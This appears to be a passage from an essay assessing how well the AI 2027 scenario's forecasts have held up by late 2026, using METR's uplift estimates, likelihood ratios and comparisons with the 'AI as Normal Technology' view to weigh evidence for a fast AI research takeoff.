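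### Is that five months ahead of AI 2027?

The figure of 1.7 comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate of the acceleration with METR's guess that AI caused 80% of it. An index that rises 1.9 times as fast as before has sped up by 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which added to the original rate of 1 gives 1.7. They concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027. Their pace score for uplift was 0.17 in February, and a five-month lead in November would make it about 1.26.

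Their 1.7 can't be compared directly with the scenario's uplift of 1.9 for the end of 2026, because the 1.7 applies to all of Anthropic's measured progress, including progress from growing computing power, while uplift applies only to algorithmic progress. A grader who treated 1.7 as uplift would match it to about July 2026 in the scenario and conclude that Anthropic was three months behind.

AI 2027's own rule allows a rough conversion. If computing power provides half of ordinary progress and its growth does not change, then:

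overall pace = (1 + research uplift) ÷ 2

An overall pace of 1.7 therefore needs an uplift of 2.4. The next table applies the rule to the range METR considered plausible, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case.

| METR's estimate of total pace | Pace with AI's share alone | Equivalent research uplift | When the scenario reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | About 1.5 | Early 2026 |
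| 1.9 | 1.72 | About 2.4 | Around the start of 2027 |
| 3 | 2.6 | About 4.2 | March 2027 |

The central estimate puts Anthropic two or three months ahead of the scenario in October 2026, with a plausible range from about eight months behind to five months ahead. Lifland and colleagues recognised the difference in units, since they stressed that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Their longer lead must therefore come from a different conversion. For example, if algorithms provided only a quarter of ordinary progress, an overall pace of 1.7 would need an uplift of 3.8, which OpenBrain reaches around March 2027.

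The conversion also assumes that an index point always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The AI Futures Project makes the same assumption in its forecasting model. If points have become easier to gain on tests that a computer can mark, Anthropic's real progress has accelerated less than the index. There is a smaller error in the other direction, because METR compared the present with a period in which AI already helped researchers a little, while AI 2027 measures uplift against research without any AI.

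The claim that Anthropic is ahead of AI 2027 is reasonable, but "five months" is too precise. The claim also covers only the state of research in late 2026. The scenario's uplift more than quadruples between March and September 2027, and METR's October measurements can't show whether Anthropic's will.

### The November forecasts

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the authors' forecasting model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 during 2026. After METR published its results, everyone who wrote the November update expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody slowed development substantially. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

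They estimated the date in several ways. Keeping only the runs of their forecasting model that matched METR's 1.7 gave a median of February 2027. Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line gave July or September. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. AI 2027 has the superhuman AI researcher arriving by September 2027.

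The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic, and several rely on the same acceleration. An error in METR's estimate would affect them at once. The February 2027 date also requires AI to already have a high level of research taste. In the median run, AI had the taste of an average researcher by September 2026. The forecasting model derives this from the acceleration, but METR tested public models in November and found little sign of such taste.

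Mowshowitz, usually among the more alarmed commentators, thought the authors had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were making up for not having believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, which would explain why forecasts moved so much more than his did after a single investigation.

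Naam offers the strongest evidence on the other side, which comes from how well agents do real tasks at OpenAI and Google. He uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published comparable detail. His findings and METR's can both be right, because Naam looks at how long a task agents can complete reliably, while METR looked at how fast a company's models are improving. An agent that often fails can still speed up researchers who check its work.

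Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. A superhuman AI researcher would have to work without people, so the failures Naam describes would matter much more. His evidence therefore barely weakens the estimate of 1.7 for October 2026, but it is a good reason to doubt that the trend leads to full automation within a year.

### Whether adoption outside AI companies matters

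OpenBrain's takeoff happens inside its own data centres. By September 2027 its AIs do nearly all the research, and they don't need hospitals, banks or factories to use them first. Anthropic's experience fits this part of the scenario, since its staff reported their largest gains from models that no customer could use. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against the takeoff, which depends most on adoption by AI researchers.

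Customers still help pay for the chips. If firms tried AI, found little benefit and cancelled, developers would lose revenue and investors might stop covering their losses. Computing power would then grow more slowly, but only after a delay, because companies have already bought many of the chips and started building the data centres they will use in 2027. Poor adoption could therefore postpone a takeoff expected in 2029 much more than one expected next summer.

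In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give adoption a larger role. They argue that people and institutions take decades to make full use of a powerful new technology, and that developers need experience from real use to make AI work well outside tests. With self-driving cars, for example, each expansion to more roads gives engineers new failures to learn from, but they can expand only as quickly as safety allows.

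AI research is probably one of the fields where this limit is weakest. A company can try out an AI researcher on its own projects, where many experiments give results within hours or days, and train the next model on those results. Mistakes usually waste only time and computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more persuasive for work where feedback takes years, such as drug development or public administration, and for judging which large research projects are worth doing.

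AI 2027 could be roughly correct about research speed in 2027 and still wrong about what follows. Its AIs transform industry and gain power over the physical world very quickly, but an AI that was superhuman at AI research might have to learn those skills slowly, from real customers and machines. Adoption results are therefore better evidence about the chapters after the takeoff than about the takeoff's date.

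### How one parameter can decide a forecast

Bio Anchors, a draft forecast that Cotra published in 2020 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows what can happen when one variable matters much more than the rest. She used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, then forecast when someone could afford that much. Her median was around 2050, far later than most forecasters in the field would now say.

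Bio Anchors was roughly right about spending, forecasting that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. Its large error was in algorithmic progress. It assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, this requirement had been halving about every eight months.

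If the computing power needed halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 16 over ten years, compared with a factor of about 33,000 if it halves every eight months. As a simplified example, suppose an AI needs a billion times more effective compute than today's models have, and computing power doubles every year. Developers would reach that target in about 21 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and in 12 at the faster rate.

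A grader who scored Bio Anchors by category could have given it a respectable average, because one bad result would have counted no more than the accurate spending forecast. Its date would still have been far too late. To judge a forecast like this, the grader has to know both how large the error in each category is and how much the final date depends on that category.

Revised estimates of uplift have already changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts twice. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the forecasting model behind AI 2027 had. A significant part of that change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, the project moved its dates earlier again, mainly because it had raised its estimate of this speedup.

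A simple model that the authors used in August 2026 shows how sensitive the date of fully automated coding is. The model assumes that coding uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that AI would have fully automated coding when uplift reached 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes slightly more than four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

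If coding uplift in August was 1.2, the higher of the two estimates from METR's follow-up trial, the gain starts at 0.2 and the date of full automation moves to about May 2029. If it was 1.04, the lower estimate, the date moves to spring 2030. Kokotajlo had good reasons to think both figures were too low. But the range from METR's estimates to his own is enough to move the date by two years, even if everyone agrees about compute, revenue and how fast the gain is growing.

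## How much early results reveal about a fast takeoff

A correct forecast improves a forecaster's record, but it supports the theory behind the forecast only if rival theories made the result less likely. If AI 2027 and its critics all predicted that companies would spend far more on data centres, the increase isn't evidence for either side's view of superintelligence. AI 2027 could therefore be accurate so far without giving readers much reason to believe its central claim, that AI research will speed itself up dramatically.

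Alexander, who wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo and colleagues, argued in October 2025 that the scenario's apparent early success wasn't necessarily much evidence about its later chapters. Commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027*, he noted that the early predictions mostly extended benchmark trends, while the later ones depended on a more controversial theory of recursive self-improvement.

### Likelihood ratios

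Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the observation if the rival is true

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of exactly 1 doesn't change the odds, however difficult the forecast looked. To update a belief, a grader multiplies the odds by the ratio. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.25 (20 divided by 80).

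The numbers in this example are invented. A grader wants to know whether a takeoff like AI 2027's will happen in 2027, and checks five forecasts. The four about investment (revenue, valuations, capital spending and data-centre capacity) come true. The grader thinks each had a 65% chance of coming true if the takeoff will happen and a 50% chance if it won't, so each hit has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The fifth forecast, about research uplift, fails. The grader thinks that failure had a 20% chance if the takeoff will happen and a 50% chance if it won't, so its likelihood ratio is 0.4.

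| How the grader treats the four hits | Ratio for investment | Ratio for uplift | Combined ratio | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As independent evidence | 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 2.86 | 0.4 | 1.14 | 22% |
| As effects of one cause, counted once | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 12% |

AI 2027 gets four out of five forecasts right in both rows. This evidence slightly favours a takeoff in 2027 if the hits are independent, but roughly halves the odds of one if they share a single cause.

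The miss on uplift in this example resembles AI 2027's record in February 2026. By November, METR's investigation at Anthropic suggested that uplift was close to the scenario's path or ahead of it. Replacing the miss (ratio 0.4) with an equally strong hit (ratio 2.5) would raise the combined ratio to about 3.3, with investment counted once. The 20% chance would then rise to 45% instead of falling to 12%.

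### Why the investment results overlap

Revenue, valuations and capital spending tend to rise together because each helps cause the others. Investors pay more for a company whose sales are growing, and the company spends their money on computing power. That gives cloud companies a reason to build data centres, which let the company serve more customers. Enthusiasm for AI can also raise all three at once, and a loss of confidence would lower them all.

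OpenAI's valuation was about 25 times its annualized revenue both at the end of 2025 and in November 2026, so a grader who had already counted revenue would have learned little from the valuation.

Linked results can also diverge. In the comments on the forum post *Comments on AI 2027*, one participant thought that if AGI were close in 2027, revenue would rise and investment would continue, even if it grew more slowly. Another replied that investors ultimately value profit, not growth for its own sake. On that view, revenue could keep rising while funding stopped, and a grader would then draw different conclusions from the two results.

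Correlation also limits how much evidence a long list of hits can provide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investment boom has a 65% chance of happening if the takeoff is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. Each investment forecast has a 90% chance of coming true in a boom and a 30% chance without one. One hit then has a likelihood ratio of 1.15. Multiplying four of those together gives 1.75, but the correct ratio for all four hits is only 1.29. Even a hundred hits couldn't raise it above 1.3, because they can only confirm that there is a boom.

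To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a grader should ask how surprising each new result is given the results already counted. After strong revenue and capital spending, a rise in data-centre capacity is hardly surprising, whether or not a fast takeoff is coming.

The AI 2027 team faced the same problem with its own forecasts. In an August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck that coding uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave about the same date for full automation of coding, and that this made him somewhat more confident. But all three calculations used the same forecasting model, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power and algorithms. The model also assumed that revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. If capability grew more slowly than the team assumed, all three dates would be too early.

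The same people also chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of a simple uplift model before choosing some of his inputs. The agreement is still some evidence, since the methods could have given dates decades apart, but agreement among three independent teams would have been much stronger evidence.

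Kokotajlo gave AI 2027's own record a small role in his forecast. He used the estimate that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace as a fourth way to predict when coding would be fully automated, and it led him to move his forecast one month earlier.

### When the views begin to differ

Newman, who chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, compared an "explosive" view of AI's future with an "it's complicated" view, in which practical obstacles greatly slow progress and its effects. In his essay for Second Thoughts, he wrote that the two views make the same predictions until "strong AGI" arrives. If he is right, any result before then is equally likely under both views (a likelihood ratio of 1), so AI 2027's early hits can't favour either.

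Lifland objected that, taken literally, this meant nobody would get any evidence until strong AGI arrived, yet much of Newman's essay tried to work out which way the evidence pointed. Lifland expected plenty of evidence before then, though people would need to interpret it carefully and run informative experiments. He worried that many wouldn't change their minds because there might be no obvious "smoking guns".

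Newman agreed that he had overstated the point. He changed the sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much", and thought even that might be inadequate. Neither now claims that the early evidence is worthless or decisive. They disagree about how far the ratios are from 1, and neither has published the probabilities needed to calculate them.

Other work by the AI 2027 team gives Newman's weaker claim considerable support. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of AI 2027 and Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out what the two teams agreed on.

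The Asterisk article defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams expected AI to remain a broadly normal technology until then. They thought that when AI automated one part of research, another part would become the bottleneck, so progress would speed up but not dramatically. In a footnote, the AI 2027 team added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if the last stages took a long time.

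Both teams also thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best people on nearly all the benchmarks then in use, including SWE-bench and RE-Bench. High scores are therefore poor evidence for either view. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests are poor measures of real work and expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts a smaller gap between tests and real work, and treats RE-Bench as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research.

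Failures at simple tasks are weak evidence too. Neither team would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, so the AI 2027 team had allowed for an agent bungling a booking in 2026.

Even a surprising result may not favour one team over the other. Kapoor and colleagues expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and so did the other team. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 nearly contradicted that forecast, although Alpöge directed the project, so Claude did not work entirely alone. To count the proof in one team's favour, a grader would have to know which team had thought such a result more likely.

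Matthew Barnett, a forecaster quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, expected AI 2027 to look roughly correct until about 2029. Yet he did not expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, or the share of people in the workforce to fall by half. For someone with his view, even several more years of apparent success would be no reason to expect a fast takeoff.

### Does the scenario contain two stories?

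One reader of Newman's essay argued that AI 2027 tells two stories. In the first, AI improves in a fairly ordinary way until early 2027. In the second, it leaps from doing well on benchmarks to taking over most office work, which the reader considered a huge break with what came before. On this reading, the results for 2025 and 2026 test only the first story. Newman replied that his own view was similar.

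Change becomes far faster in the 2027 chapters of AI 2027, but AI is already speeding up AI research by a growing amount during 2026. Results from 2026 can therefore provide early evidence about the process that drives the takeoff. Finding no speedup at all in late 2026 would be good evidence against a takeoff in 2027. Finding some speedup would be less decisive, because skeptics of a fast takeoff also expect AI to speed up research moderately.

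The objection is stronger for what happens after coding is fully automated. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by the programmer Taylor Lunt, examines the numbers behind that part of the scenario. Lunt explains that AI 2027 gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be close to a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, it estimated that people would need about four years to close the gap without AI's help. It put the next step, to an AI far better than the best human researchers, at 19 years of human work, which a 25-fold speedup would shorten to months.

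Lunt traced these figures to intuition. He asked why the 19 years couldn't be one month or a thousand years, and why the speedup couldn't be 2.5 or 2,500. Nobody can answer him with results from 2025 or 2026, because there has not yet been a superhuman coder to measure. A company could match all the scenario's figures for revenue, chips and benchmark scores and still take ten years over a step that takes months in AI 2027.

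In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about nine months after coding is fully automated. Lifland's own median for that gap was two years, and he gave about a one in five chance that it would take more than ten. So even if the scenario proved right about everything up to the arrival of the superhuman coder, he would still be very uncertain about how long superintelligence would take.

Early hits can still help indirectly, by showing that a forecaster has good judgment. Kokotajlo deserves some extra trust because he has done well before. But the later chapters require a different skill, because the takeoff they describe depends on machines that don't exist yet. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo explained that he made his successful 2021 predictions by reasoning through what people could do with existing technology.

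### What other forecasters expected

The survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI analysed also asked when machines would outperform people at every task. Those who expected this by 2030 predicted the results for 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the 2025 results don't clearly separate fast views from slower ones.

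The errors also went in both directions. The median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, against an actual 81%) and too low for revenue, at about half the actual figure. On FrontierMath, the forecast of 40% was almost exactly right. OpenAI raised its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance.

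The revenue error is the best evidence in the survey that AI was becoming useful faster than people thought. Respondents started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Even if they had known the correct figure of $6.4 billion and tripled it, the fastest growth many of them assumed, they would have forecast $19.2 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

However, the survey can't compare AI 2027 with a truly sceptical view. The organisers recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI, and 90% of respondents expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2040. Most of the "slow" group were therefore people Narayanan and Kapoor would consider very optimistic about AI's speed.

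Epoch AI also explained that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades, because they may think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ crucially on this point. If both expect the same score, observing it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't favor either view.

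Revenue may not be a better test of a fast takeoff, because Erdil had already taken its growth into account. In a forecast quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, he wrote that extending current revenue growth would imply full automation of remote work within ten years, but he gave that outcome only about a 30% chance. Strong revenue in 2026 should raise that figure somewhat, but automating remote work over ten years is still very different from an intelligence explosion within one year.

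Forecasts of the time horizon differed more. In 2025, Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. If he meant working weeks, his forecast implies about 15 hours in late November 2026. METR reported about 40 hours, which is 1.4 doublings above his path. It is also probably about four doublings below the end-of-year value in AI 2027's original forecasting model. METR's result therefore counts against a slow path like Greenblatt's, but more strongly against the scenario's path.

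Some forecasts were more aggressive than AI 2027's. Anthropic expected AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. If early 2027 passes without such AI, AI 2027 will look better than Anthropic's forecast but no better than Redwood's. A likelihood ratio compares two views, so "evidence for AI 2027" means little unless the grader names the alternative.

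### Lunt's sceptical predictions

Lunt published his predictions so that he could fairly claim to have been right. He expected that by the end of 2027, AI would not meaningfully improve itself, fully automate AI research, or outperform most coders or AI researchers. He thought large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) would reach a widely acknowledged plateau.

He considered the scenario's forecasts of computing power basically reasonable, so their success is not evidence against his view. He also expected AI to work much longer without supervision, especially on simple, well-specified tasks, and to keep winning praise for its results in mathematics contests. He therefore partly predicted the longer time horizons on METR's tasks.

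He expected a plateau because he thought these models were good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but poor at making new connections between ideas. He thought they memorise many separate patterns instead of forming general concepts, and that their design makes it hard to explore several ideas and abandon the bad ones. The Riemann proof is a serious problem for this argument, because no model could have recalled a proof that nobody had found. METR's November measurements also showed no slowdown.

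This weakens Lunt's theory much more than it supports AI 2027's. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, agreed with most of Lunt's list in the median case because he had expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario. He thought it more likely than not that AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, as Lunt had predicted.

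Lunt and Lifland differed in how sure they were, which affects how much each result should count. As an invented example, suppose Lunt is 95% sure that something won't happen and Lifland is 60% sure. If it doesn't happen, the probability Lifland gave that outcome divided by the probability Lunt gave it is 0.63, which favours Lunt slightly. If it does happen, the ratio is 40% divided by 5%, or 8, which favours Lifland strongly. Lunt would need between four and five independent successes to make up for one failure. A sceptic can therefore make more correct predictions and still have the overall evidence favour the other side.

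### Observations that would separate the views

Several results that people often cite for or against AI 2027 have ratios close to 1. The following comparison simplifies the two teams' positions.

| Observation | AI 2027's view | The normal-technology view | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the maximum score on current benchmarks | Likely | Likely | Barely |
| Agents still fail at some simple errands | Possible until at least 2029 | Likely for much longer | Barely |
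| Research gets faster as AI does more of it | Growth in uplift itself speeds up | Work that AI can't do limits the gain | Yes, if uplift gets well above 2 |
| AI chooses valuable experiments without help | Likely around the time it automates research | Unlikely without long experience of real use | Yes |
| AI systems build much better successors on their own | Likely within about ten years | Unlikely to lead to superintelligence | Yes |

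Most of the disagreement concerns that last observation. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes the main dispute as whether recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside obstacles would stop it from producing superintelligence, but they have acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

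An assistant that handled a wide range of personal tasks without special setup would also be informative. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if one appeared in 2025 or 2026. Astra's score of 80% on OpenAI's test of everyday tasks is impressive, but people couldn't safely leave an assistant unsupervised if it made mistakes that often. The absence of such an assistant would reveal little, because only its arrival would surprise Narayanan and neither team would be surprised if it didn't appear.

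Lifland considers research taste more important to the speed of the takeoff than any result AI 2027 forecast for 2025 or 2026. He told AXRP host Filan that the key number is how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general, and that there was hardly any public research on it. The AI Futures Project reported that by August 2026, preliminary results from P-Zero Research had put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks that a computer can mark. AI looked much weaker on METR's less tidy tasks in November. If models also began to match good researchers at designing original studies, sceptics would lose one of their best reasons for expecting human judgment to hold back the loop.

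Graders also need to separate the date of a takeoff from its speed. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, AI 2027's dates will be wrong, but a takeoff in 2031 could still be just as fast. Nobody can observe how long the final steps take until AI has automated coding. Before then, the most useful measurements track how uplift and research taste change together, particularly inside companies whose best models the public can't use. In their joint article, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they were working on measures to tell the two futures apart. Those measures will be most useful if both teams publish their probabilities for each result before it is known.
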